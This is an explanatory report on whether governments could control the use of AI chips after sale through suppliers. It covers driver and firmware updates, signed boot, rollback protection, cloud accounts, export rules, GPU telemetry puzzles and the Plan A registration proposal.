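# Driver updates, warranties and cloud accounts as levers for controlling the use of AI chips

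## What a GPU's user still needs from suppliers after buying it

Post-sale control of AI chips is the idea that a government could limit who carries out very large computations by working through the companies that chip users still deal with after a purchase. These companies write software updates, repair broken boards and run the cloud accounts of users who rent. If the law required them to refuse to serve certain customers, even a customer who owned many chips might find them harder to use. How much harder depends on what the customer still needs from others, which is mostly determined by engineering and contracts.

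After the sale, a chip's user still depends on suppliers, including the chip's designer, the server maker, the repairer and the cloud provider. Anything these suppliers can withhold or attach conditions to is a lever for controlling how the chip is used.

### The chip, and why one is not enough

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, which involves doing the same small calculation for each of a million pixels. Training or running a neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can calculate many entries of the result at the same time.

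An AI chip is a GPU or similar processor built for data centers. It differs from a gaming card mainly in its memory and connections, and less in its arithmetic. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, an AI chip released in 2022, lists 80 gigabytes of memory, readable at 3.35 terabytes a second, and links to neighbouring chips that carry 900 gigabytes a second. The GeForce RTX 4090, a top gaming card from the same year, has 24 gigabytes of memory and no such links. The boundary is blurry, though, and in October 2023 the US government added the RTX 4090 to its list of products that need an export licence, alongside the data-center chips. NVIDIA's data-center business brought in $89.0 billion of the $96.2 billion in quarterly revenue that the company reported in August 2026.

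Large AI systems need thousands of these chips, partly for memory. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, fills 2,000 gigabytes, so storing it takes 25 H100s. Training takes several times as many because the software also keeps running totals for each number.

Time is the tighter constraint. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a well-run training job may get about 4×10^14 useful operations per second from each. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 7,900 years on one chip, eight years on 1,000 chips, and 29 days on 100,000 chips. These figures optimistically assume that larger clusters lose no time to coordination.

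Compute is the usual word for an amount of calculation, available or used. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) equates 450,000 chips, one estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with one to two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. This implies that a leading system holds between 225,000 and 450,000 chips. That range is very rough because the estimate mixes chips of different strengths.

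### Who has a contract with whom

NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026) lists the firms that manufacture its products. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung make the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the product. All of these firms have contracts with NVIDIA rather than with the eventual user.

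NVIDIA's direct customers include server makers, distributors and system integrators (firms that combine machines from several makers into a working installation). A server maker buys chips or whole boards and builds them into machines. It may sell a machine directly to the final owner, or to a distributor, who sells it to the owner through a reseller. Each sale is a separate contract. An owner who buys from a reseller has a contract with that reseller and possibly a warranty from the server maker, but has usually never signed a purchase agreement with NVIDIA.

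NVIDIA makes most of its sales through purchase orders, which customers can generally cancel, change or delay without penalty. Once the goods have arrived and the buyer has paid, few obligations remain under the order itself. The warranty, any support agreement and the software licence still apply.

Whoever installs NVIDIA's driver accepts a software licence directly from NVIDIA, no matter how many times the hardware has been resold. This gives NVIDIA a legal relationship with nearly every user of its chips, but a weak one, because a person can accept the terms without showing who they are or where the hardware is.

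NVIDIA seems to know its largest final users very well. Two direct customers accounted for 36% of its revenue in fiscal 2026, and it estimates that some indirect customers, who buy through others, each account for 10% or more. It has to estimate even these indirect customers' purchases, so it presumably knows much less about a firm that bought a few dozen servers third-hand. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner in an interview that chip designers often do not sell to end users and that each extra transaction gives smugglers another opening.

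Cloud providers such as CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure acquire the machines and rent out time on them, which adds another contract, between the provider and the renter. That contract covers a service, so the renter never owns a chip to resell, repair or carry away.

### What has to be in place for a chip to run

A chip can't run a researcher's program without several layers of software and equipment, which come from different suppliers.

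Firmware, the lowest layer of software, runs on the chip itself and handles jobs such as starting up and managing power. The chip's designer supplies it, often through the server maker, and the chip checks the firmware's cryptographic signature before running it.

The driver sits above the firmware and is the software on the host computer that lets programs use the chip. It has two parts, as Metzger, Markettos and colleagues explain in *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*. The lower part runs with full privileges inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It controls the hardware directly, responds when the GPU signals that it needs attention, and manages the tables that determine which memory the GPU can reach. The upper part runs alongside ordinary programs and passes their requests down. GPU vendors develop the lower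 part, which reaches users either with the operating system or as a separate package. It is often closed source, meaning that outsiders cannot read the code, and it can be very large. One of the GPU drivers in Linux has more than three million lines, so an AI developer who lost access to the vendor's driver could not quickly write a replacement.

Users also need programming libraries, which are collections of ready-made routines for the operations that AI programs use most. NVIDIA's libraries are part of CUDA, the platform developers use to program its GPUs. NVIDIA says more than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and its other tools. It delivers much of this software with the hardware and sells some separately, including AI Enterprise, a suite of tools for building and running AI applications. Much of the software that runs on top of CUDA is open source, and no single company can take it back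 from people who already have a copy.

All of this runs on a host system, which is a server with ordinary processors, memory, storage and an operating system, plus the network that joins servers together. In large installations the network matters nearly as much as the chips. NVIDIA also sells networking equipment, which brought in more than $31 billion in fiscal 2026, and it increasingly sells complete systems. One of its designs puts 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in a single liquid-cooled system. An operator with such a system depends on fewer suppliers, and more heavily on each, than one who assembled servers from parts.

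A renter also needs a cloud account. The provider manages the firmware, the host system and usually the lower part of the driver, while the renter logs in and supplies a program and data.

### What the operator needs once and what keeps coming up

An operator must obtain some of these things only once but must go back to the supplier for others. This difference largely determines how much a supplier can achieve by refusing.

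| What the operator needs | Usual supplier | To start work | Later on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Chip designer, often via the server maker | A working version, present at delivery | Fixes for faults and security holes |
| Driver | Chip designer | A version that matches the chip and the operating system | Security fixes, support for newer operating systems |
| Programming libraries | Chip designer, open-source projects | A version that runs today's models | Support for new kinds of model, more speed |
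| Server and network | Server maker, network supplier | The equipment and its setup | Spare parts and repairs |
| Paid software and support | Chip designer or server maker | Optional | For as long as the subscription runs |
| Cloud account (renters only) | Cloud provider | An accepted application | Every hour of use |

Someone who owns the chips can put off getting nearly everything in the last column. A cluster with working firmware, a matching driver and a full set of libraries will still train the same sort of model next month even if its owner never contacts NVIDIA again. An ordinary H100 runs without requesting authorization from NVIDIA. The company itself promotes air-gapped installations, which have no connection to outside networks, for customers who care about secrecy or national control. It could hardly offer these if the chips needed regular contact with the company.

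The losses from going without software updates are harder to measure. NVIDIA tells shareholders that improvements to its software bring "continuous performance gains" over the life of a system, and a cluster without updates would miss those. It would also accumulate known security holes, and Metzger and colleagues describe a "seemingly endless tide" of reported vulnerabilities in GPU drivers. The danger depends on who else can reach the machine. A cloud provider that runs strangers' programs on shared servers cannot leave such holes open for long, but a private operator running its own code on an isolated network might tolerate them for years. Hardware failures are different because a dead chip is unusable until someone replaces it, and in a cluster of thousands, chips fail constantly.

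The renter is in a much weaker position. Everything the renter uses belongs to the provider, and the dependence is hourly.

### Export controls in outline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the rules on exporting AI chips. Exporters need a licence to send chips above certain performance limits to China and a number of other countries, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips are going. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed licence applications for some less advanced chips bound for China case by case, up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on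 November 19. It adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies that meet reporting duties. It also extends the controls to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and other embargoed countries. NVIDIA reports that the controls have also restricted what some users can do after a chip is sold, including how they use, resell, repair and transfer it.

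### Three operators with the same 1,000 chips

Whether a lever works depends heavily on who operates the chips, so it helps to test each lever against the same three imaginary operators. Each runs 1,000 identical H100-class chips in 125 servers of eight, and each chip does about 4×10^14 useful operations per second. Each operator's chips together do 4×10^17 operations per second, or about 10^24 in thirty days and 1.3×10^25 in a year. Each cluster is substantial, though a few hundred times smaller than the leading supercomputers. At full load, its chips alone draw up to 700 kilowatts.

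The *direct buyer* ordered the servers new from a server maker, which has the buyer's name, the delivery address and the serial numbers. The buyer has a warranty and a support agreement, and downloads updates in its own name. A supplier could therefore identify this buyer if it decided to refuse it warranty service, support or updates.

The *second buyer* has the same servers but bought them from a reseller. The sale may be legitimate, since companies sell equipment when they upgrade or go bankrupt. The chips may also have been diverted, meaning moved to a place or user that the export rules forbid. The two cases can look alike from the outside. The second buyer can be sure of a contract only with the reseller. Any warranty may have stayed with the first owner, and the server maker's records may still list the chips at the first owner's address.

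The *renter* owns no hardware and uses 1,000 chips in somebody else's building through an account with a cloud provider. The provider knows at least who pays the bill, but may not know who is behind the work.

The November rule could already affect the renter. It applies once a data center provides more than 12,000,000 in "total processing performance" to companies from embargoed countries or Macau, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, and the renter's 1,000 chips exceed it with a total of 15.8 million. If the renter's parent company were in China, the data center would need a licence to keep serving the renter, unless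 the work was covered by the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show people.

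## The argument for regulating a few suppliers instead of every machine

The November rule regulates the data center, although the US government is worried about what the renter will do there. This is the practical choice for a regulator because the data center has an address and an owner who wants to stay in business, and the owner can end the renter's work by closing one account. Post-sale control applies the same reasoning to other suppliers.

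For that to work, five premises have to be true together:

1. After the purchase, users still depend on a small number of suppliers.
2. Users cannot cheaply replace what a supplier withholds, whether by doing without it, making it themselves or getting it elsewhere.
3. The supplier can tell which customers to refuse.
4. A government can make the supplier refuse them.
5. Wrongful refusals cost less than the misuse that the system prevents.

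A user escapes if any of the first four is false for that user, and the three operators with 1,000 chips would escape for different reasons. The direct buyer may manage without the updates, the suppliers may not know that the second buyer exists, and the renter may hide who is behind the account.

The last premise compares two quantities. Let *p* be the share of refused customers who would really have misused their chips, and *q* the chance that a refusal stops such a customer. Let *H* be the harm from one case of misuse, and *W* the cost of refusing one innocent customer. Refusals then do more good than harm when

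*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

If one refused customer in 1,000 is dangerous, and a refusal stops half of the dangerous ones, refusals do more good than harm only if a case of misuse is at least about 2,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Misuse could easily be that bad when a customer wants help with a biological weapon, but probably not when a customer is late with a form. The formula also connects the premises, because a supplier that knows its customers better raises *p*, the share of refused customers who are dangerous, and one whose product is harder to replace raises *q*, the share of those dangerous customers whom a refusal stops.

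The following sections test the premises on one lever after another, beginning with driver and firmware updates.

### What makes a good gatekeeper

Legal scholars have studied this kind of enforcement for decades, mostly in finance. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might have prevented but neither committed nor profited from. He called it gatekeeper liability when a private party can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. The wider question covers accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people without permission to work.

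Scholars who follow Kraakman usually set four conditions for this approach to work. The first is that the misconduct is serious and ordinary penalties fail to deter it. Otherwise the government could punish the wrongdoer directly. AI chips meet this condition only in part. An American prosecutor can do little to a company in a country that will not cooperate, and a fine does not undo a dangerous training run, but a large American cloud company is easy to sue.

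Regulating a gatekeeper also makes sense only if it lacks enough reason of its own to refuse customers who would misuse its product. This is plausible for chip suppliers, since they earn money from the customers they accept and the harm from misuse falls mostly on others.

The most demanding condition is that gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or what alternatives the market offers. This condition combines the premises about dependence, replacement and compulsion. Auditors meet it unusually well because securities law requires a listed company to publish audited accounts. A company whose auditor resigns must find another or openly break the law. No comparable law requires a chip's owner to obtain the latest driver, so the supplier's power depends on how much the owner would lose without it.

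Finally, legal rules must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. This condition corresponds to the premises about telling customers apart and about wrongful refusals. A supplier's existing records matter so much because they lower the cost of detection. A server maker that already holds a delivery address can check it for almost nothing, while one that has to investigate a chain of resellers may spend more than the repair is worth.

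Governments later applied the same approach to internet companies. Since 1998, US copyright law has protected a web host from damages if, among other things, it promptly removes infringing material after a complaint. The complainant finds the material, so the host spends little on detection. But hosts have reason to remove too much, because ignoring a valid complaint risks a lawsuit, while removing lawful material usually risks upsetting one customer. A publisher whose material is removed can also move to a host in another country. A chip supplier penalized only for serving the wrong customers would have the same reason to refuse too many. Its customers would find it harder to switch suppliers, at least where the chip accepts only software that the supplier has signed.

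*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how regulators now make some firms police the businesses they deal with. These firms must reserve a contractual right to inspect the other business, and must pressure or punish it when they find violations. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a poorly designed version creates a large area of unaccountable authority. Under this model, a chip designer would require customer checks in its contracts with server makers, which would require the same checks in their contracts with resellers. The designer could then learn about buyers beyond its direct customers, but the contracts would not stop a reseller from lying unless someone inspected it.

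### Why computing power looks easy to control

The case for compute governance, which means regulating AI through the computing power it needs, rests on the properties of the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five of them. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, requires compute, and the amount used for training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. Large clusters of chips are physically conspicuous. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, so they can set thresholds. They can also keep chips from someone, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Finally, the industry is concentrated, with TSMC alone making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

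These are good reasons to control the sale of chips, but weaker reasons for control after the sale. TSMC is the narrowest point in the supply chain, but it has no dealings with a cluster's owner and nothing more to withhold once the chips are sold. Control after the sale depends on suppliers that the user still needs, and some of these, such as repair shops and small cloud providers, may number in the hundreds.

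A bigger difficulty is that drivers can be copied. Compute is controllable because it is physical, but a driver is a file that a permitted customer can duplicate at no cost. Refusing it to someone else therefore achieves little unless the chip itself can detect that they aren't authorized to use it. Spare parts and cloud time can't be copied, because a broken board needs a physical replacement and an hour rented on a chip is unavailable to anyone else. So although all these levers concern the same chips, they share the advantages of compute to very different degrees.

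The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one arrangement that relies on developers' continuing dependence on cloud providers. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud providers would check for this notification before granting access to large amounts of compute. The check would not affect smaller customers. The Board compares it with existing requirements for airlines to check passenger lists and banks to verify their customers' identities. It also notes that developers could avoid the check by renting compute in a country that has not joined the arrangement.

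### What it would take to monitor each machine

The alternative is to have each chip, or a device attached to it, report what the chip is doing. A regulator would then not need suppliers to judge their customers, because the evidence would come from the machine. This requires measurements that the machine's owner cannot falsify.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explains that today's chips offer few of these. Telemetry is data that a device sends about its own operation. An H100 keeps counters of its activity, but whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them. The chip has no sealed log, and its closed firmware makes it hard for outsiders to check how it produces the figures it reports. NVIDIA also offers a confidential computing mode, which shields a customer's work from the host and lets the chip prove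 what software it is running. Researchers have broken this mode at low cost, and NVIDIA does not promise that it will withstand advanced physical attacks. The mode was also built to keep work private, while a regulator wants an account of that work.

Monfared and colleagues therefore tried to check what a chip is doing without trusting it. A remote computer, the challenger, sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with another job, or has moved data that it should be holding, the answer should arrive late. They designed four kinds of puzzle.

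In the first, the GPU searches for an input *x* whose hash, a number computed from *x* by an unpredictable-looking formula, falls below a target. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the search takes 1/*p* tries on average. The formula uses a lot of memory, so a GPU short of memory will be slower. On a T4, a small data-center GPU, the solving times varied as widely as theory predicts, so the challenger needs many of them before it can conclude anything. A small language model occupying about 2 gigabytes of memory on the same GPU delayed the answers somewhat, and one occupying about 9 gigabytes delayed them more.

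The second puzzle is a long chain of squarings in which each step needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot shorten it. Solving times on the T4 were much steadier and grew almost in proportion to the chain's length.

The third is a large matrix multiplication, which uses the same circuits as most AI work. To check whether *C* = *AB*, the challenger picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For *n* × *n* matrices, this takes on the order of *n*² operations, compared with *n*³ for ordinary multiplication. If *r* is made up of random zeros and ones, a wrong answer passes one check at most half the time, so the five checks that the researchers used miss it at most 1 time in 32.

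The last puzzle tests the GPU's memory. The challenger fills part of it with random data, then asks at an unpredictable moment for a calculation that reads this data. An operator who has moved the data elsewhere to make room must fetch it over the slower link to the host. Fetching 10 gigabytes over a link of 64 gigabytes a second takes about 0.16 seconds, while an H100 can read the same amount from its own memory in 0.003 seconds.

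The researchers call their measurements heuristic indicators, not proofs. A late answer suggests that the GPU was doing other work, but does not show what kind. It could have been protein folding, for example. The tests with language models also used single small GPUs, so they do not show that an inspector could follow a training run across 100,000 chips. At one challenge per chip per minute, a cluster of that size would have to answer about 1,700 challenges a second.

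An operator may also not respond to the regulator at all. If the machine is in a private building abroad, the regulator must then either send an inspector or withhold something the operator needs. Monitoring therefore still needs some means of enforcement, and it cannot fully replace control through suppliers.

Better instruments may become available. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions tamper-detecting power meters that technicians could add to existing machines, and chips with verification built in. It reports that expert opinion on built-in verification between rival states ranges from "tens of millions of dollars and two years" to complete impossibility. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey of the field from 1 December, that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting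 data centers down. He says he is not a specialist, but the telemetry results support his assessment.

Regulating many small machines is also politically difficult. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political challenges for any detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

A compromise is to check companies, which takes far fewer inspectors than monitoring every machine. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that frontier AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. This works for known companies, but Lifland points out that the obvious way to cheat is to use compute that nobody is effectively monitoring.

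### Signed drivers and a periodic green light

A 2023 online proposal is an early explicit argument that regulators could control AI chips through software that the supplier keeps providing. It was based on the fact that NVIDIA sold most commercially available AI hardware and already used its driver licence terms to steer data-center customers towards its more expensive products. A regulator could therefore build on an existing commercial practice.

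Under the scheme, the chip would check each driver's cryptographic signature and run only with approved drivers. It would also disable itself unless it periodically received a "green light", a signed message from a regulator. To keep receiving the message, the owner would have to show an unbroken chain of custody, a record of everyone who had held the chip since it left the factory. Inspectors would carry out targeted and random audits, with physical access to the machines and detailed information about their use, and an owner who refused would lose the green light. The chips might also report rough patterns of use to help inspectors decide where to go, but the author thought it unrealistic to collect detailed data automatically.

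The scheme is clever because the regulator can refuse permission by doing nothing. A chip that receives no green light stops by itself, so the regulator does not have to find a hidden cluster and switch it off. The green light also creates a dependence that owners of ordinary H100s do not have today, and the regulator can use the chain of custody to identify whom to refuse. However, the scheme covers only hardware built for it, so millions of chips already in use would carry on as before. Renewable licences, which let a chip do a set amount of work and then run out, are a later development of the same idea.

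The proposal was meant to put the burden on large operators. A company with 16 H100s could normally skip the audit, while one with 140,000 could not. Cloud customers above some threshold would have to identify themselves, and the largest could face the same reporting and audit requirements as chip owners.

The scheme would not stop an extremely capable opponent, because no protection lasts forever against someone who has the hardware and software in hand. It also would not stop people from spreading a computation over many consumer machines, though the author thought this would be much harder for large training runs than for the volunteer computing projects that already worked this way. The scheme was aimed at large companies in countries where large companies mostly obey the law. For them, the technical barrier would mainly prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones unmistakable.

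An early objection was that a chip required to contact a regulator cannot work in an air-gapped installation, and that whoever grants permission can shut down critical infrastructure. The first problem is fairly simple to solve. The permission can be a small signed file, containing the chip's identity and an expiry date, that someone carries into the building. The chip can then check the signature offline. But the regulator can still shut down infrastructure by declining to sign the next file.

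The author also expected NVIDIA to accept even onerous rules, reasoning that smaller competitors would find them harder to meet. That now looks too optimistic, since NVIDIA has publicly opposed kill switches, which can disable a chip remotely.

### Plan A: registering makers, buyers and data centers

The idea reached a much larger audience in July 2026 through AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, whose authors include the forecasters Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. In its central scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040 instead of racing to build it. *AI 2040* presents the plan mainly as a recommendation. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explained the plan in *Introducing Plan A* and defended its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance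 State*, both published on Astral Codex Ten.

Under these rules, chip factories, the companies that buy chips, and the data centers that house them would register with the government and accept inspections. Companies that buy chips would also need permission to resell them. Data centers would have to resist cyberattacks, publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either government halt their work. Cruder kill switches would serve until that software was ready.

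Alexander compares this with the American rules for controlled drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors throughout the state can consult. Yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and people who have nothing to do with such drugs hardly notice the system. He expects chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few percent and to make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in the country. He guesses it would move from about the 50th percentile of US industries to the 95th, but estimates vary widely. A chip expert he consulted put the starting point at the 20th percentile, and Alexander's own first estimate put the end point at the 75th.

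The comparison works well for the number of firms, since there are fewer chip factories than drug factories and larger companies own them. It also gives a realistic picture of wrongful refusals. Alexander says that patients often miss prescriptions because something goes wrong with the process, and that there are occasional crippling shortages.

The comparison with controlled drugs works less well for dependence on the supplier. Xanax runs out, so the patient returns every month to a registered pharmacy, which can refuse each time. A chip lasts for years. Registration catches its first sale and any honest resale, but after that the government needs inspections or the planned halting software. Registration also did not prevent American distributors from shipping far more opioid painkillers than patients needed in the 2000s and 2010s. Those firms had a legal duty to report suspicious orders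 and knew their customers, but many went on supplying them.

Registering new chips would not cover those already sold. Most of these are in data centers too large to hide easily, and the plan would trace the rest through the records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. According to Alexander, the plan estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Tavenner's figure of 450,000 smuggled chips suggests that this would be difficult. If all of those stayed hidden, the governments could reach 98.5% only if at least 30 million chips existed worldwide. The Chinese government could presumably find many of the smuggled chips if it wanted to, but American suppliers' records alone would not show where they are.

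Critics have focused on what happens after the chips are found. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how to make compute visible to governments but includes no decision procedures. This is a serious gap for post-sale control, because a supplier told to refuse "misuse" needs to know who decides what counts as misuse.

Another worry is that the chips would still exist if the controls ended. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson notes that the plan would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while compute grew a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed, all of that hardware would be available for a much faster race. Any control that depends on suppliers refusing service has the same weakness, because it lasts only as long as they keep refusing, whereas a chip that was never made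 can't be used later. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, accepts that a version of the plan that mainly limited compute would be easier to enforce. He estimates that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would go about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. On that estimate, even a lever that only reduced a hostile developer's compute would slow that developer down.

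### Why consumer hardware stays outside, at least at first

Plan A leaves phones, laptops and gaming computers alone. Alexander says an H100 AI chip costs $40,000, so ordinary owners can be confident they do not have one. Connecting many small chips is a poor substitute because they have little memory and exchange data slowly. The largest successful training run spread over separate locations had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips.

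According to Alexander, the plan includes an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Suppose that people own eight billion such devices, that each can do 2×10^12 operations per second on average, and that a worldwide network could use a tenth of that capacity. Then 5% of the devices would do 8×10^19 useful operations per second, the same as 200,000 H100s, and 10% would match 400,000. That is about the size of a leading supercomputer in early 2026.

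The true share could be much higher than the assumed tenth, because a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second is about 70,000 times slower than the links between H100s. Either way, nobody could recruit hundreds of millions of devices in secret, which is why the plan does not regulate them.

Gaming cards are a harder case than phones. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* notes that some of them suit compute-intensive work and are largely exempt from export controls. Just storing a trillion-parameter model would take 84 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 25 H100s. A determined buyer might still use gaming cards for smaller jobs, and a rule that covers only data-center chips would not apply to that buyer.

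The plan would be reconsidered if consumer hardware production were on course to reach about twice its current level. Governments could then cap the total and let manufacturers trade permits, require consumer chips that cannot be used to train AI, or cap only the chips that had not been redesigned. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and sooner if AI sets off an economic boom. Redesign may be hard because graphics and AI both rely heavily on multiplying matrices. A chip that was bad at all matrix multiplication would also be bad for gaming, and a chip that blocked only AI would need a way to tell AI work from graphics.

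A trigger based on production also does not account for more efficient training methods, which reduce the share of the world's devices that a developer needs even if the number of devices stays the same. If the compute required for a given ability halved every year, that share would fall from 5 to 10% to about 1% within three years. Plan A would slow this by pausing software progress, but it would also require companies to publish their research, so anyone with enough compute could use the best methods available. Alexander accepts that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, an agreement between governments that do not trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

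## Driver and firmware updates

Plan A's halting software does not exist yet, but NVIDIA already publishes new drivers and firmware for chips that people bought years ago. A government could use these updates to begin controlling chips already in use. It could have NVIDIA withhold updates, add restrictions to them, or change the software's licence terms.

If NVIDIA withheld updates from a customer, the customer would keep its existing software and lose only what later versions add. NVIDIA would also have to recognize the customer when it tried to download an update.

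NVIDIA can release an update containing a restriction to everyone, such as a driver that slows down a certain kind of calculation, without knowing who its customers are. But the restriction would affect only customers who installed the update.

Changing the licence terms is the easiest option but also the weakest, because the chip can still do what the licence forbids. A customer who ignores the terms risks only that NVIDIA finds out and takes action.

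### How a chip checks its firmware at start-up

Withholding firmware would achieve little if customers could write their own, but digital signatures prevent this. To sign a file, NVIDIA computes the file's hash, a value that changes if any part of the file does, and transforms the hash with a secret number called the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

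Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the check on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, the generations that include the H100 and its successor, the B200:

1. When the power comes on, a small security processor inside the GPU starts up from code that nobody can change after manufacture. It runs independently of the host computer.
2. The driver on the host waits for the security processor to finish its own checks. It then sends a message giving the location of the next piece of firmware in the server's memory, along with a hash, a public key, a signature and some settings.
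3. The security processor checks the signature and starts the firmware only if the signature is valid.
4. This firmware then checks and starts a larger program, which manages the GPU from then on.
5. The driver receives a message reporting success or an error.

Since the driver supplies the public key along with the signature, the chip presumably compares the key with a value fixed in its hardware. Otherwise anyone could sign their own firmware and supply the matching key. The older Ampere generation, which includes the A100, also verifies its firmware but needs more stages and more work from the driver.

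The signature check happens inside the server. It verifies that NVIDIA approved the firmware, but not who owns the chip or what country it is in, so a smuggled H100 passes as easily as a legal one. The signature stops the owner from writing substitute firmware, but the owner can still skip the update or copy it from somebody else. Firmware that needed renewed permission, like the green light in the 2023 proposal, would be a much stronger lever.

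Some of the firmware is stored permanently on the circuit board, in a memory chip that holds the VBIOS, the GPU's basic start-up software. The rest comes with the driver. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the driver package includes the firmware files for the processor that handles start-up and management tasks on the GPU. Anyone who copies the driver therefore also gets this signed firmware.

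### What NVIDIA's open-source modules leave closed

On Linux, the usual operating system for AI clusters, the lower part of NVIDIA's driver consists of several modules that run inside the kernel. NVIDIA now publishes the source code of an open version of these modules with every driver release and recommends that version for all GPUs that support it. Blackwell and later chips work only with the open modules. The licences allow anyone to change the code and pass it on, so an operator cut off from updates could adapt the modules to a newer version of Linux or fix a security hole in them.

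The upper part of the driver, which includes the core of CUDA, remains closed, as does the firmware. Both must come from the same release as the open modules. When NVIDIA announced those modules, it explained that users cannot combine their source code with the upper part of an earlier or later release. An operator who downloaded the newest open code would still need the closed files from that release to use it.

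Linux developers are also writing an independent open-source driver, nova-core. On Hopper and Blackwell chips, it must still go through the start-up check described above and load NVIDIA's signed firmware. So even a group that rewrote all the software on the host computer would need firmware from NVIDIA, though an old copy might be enough.

### Rollback protection

Rollback protection stops a chip from accepting an older version of its firmware. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* explains how this works on the company's computers for cars. Each piece of software carries a version number, *s*, inside its signed portion. The chip stores its own number, *h*, in fuses, tiny circuits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. At start-up the system compares the two:

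- If *s* < *h*, the software is too old and does not start.
- If *s* = *h*, it starts normally.
- If *s* > *h*, it starts, and the system can burn more fuses to raise *h* to the new version.

Suppose a chip has *h* = 4 and its owner installs version 5. Once the system burns the next fuse, version 4 no longer starts, although its signature is still valid. The supplier can raise *h* only a limited number of times, because each increase uses up a fuse. One counter in the car computers has 32 fuses for updates in the field, so a supplier that raised *h* every month would run out in less than three years.

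NVIDIA's data-center products also have limits on returning to older firmware, but it is unclear from the published descriptions whether fuses enforce them. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that customers using Secure AI features on Hopper systems cannot return from firmware 1.8.0 or later to version 1.7.1 or earlier. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, reports a similar limit for the retimer, a component that cleans up electrical signals between parts of the server.

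Engineers designed rollback protection to keep attackers from reinstalling old software with known security flaws. It would also make it hard for an owner to undo a restriction after installing an update that contained one. But it has no effect on a chip that never receives the update. The direct buyer, with 125 servers, could install new firmware on one of them, run a normal training job for a week and compare the speed. If the update contained a limit, the buyer would lose some use of eight chips and keep the old firmware on the other 992.

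A supplier could defeat this test by writing a restriction that took effect months later. It could probably do this only once, because customers would then hesitate to install any update, including those that fix security holes. NVIDIA's permitted customers would have as much reason to worry as anyone else.

### Why an installed driver keeps working

A cluster can run without contacting NVIDIA because an installed driver is a set of files on the server's disk, with no expiry date.

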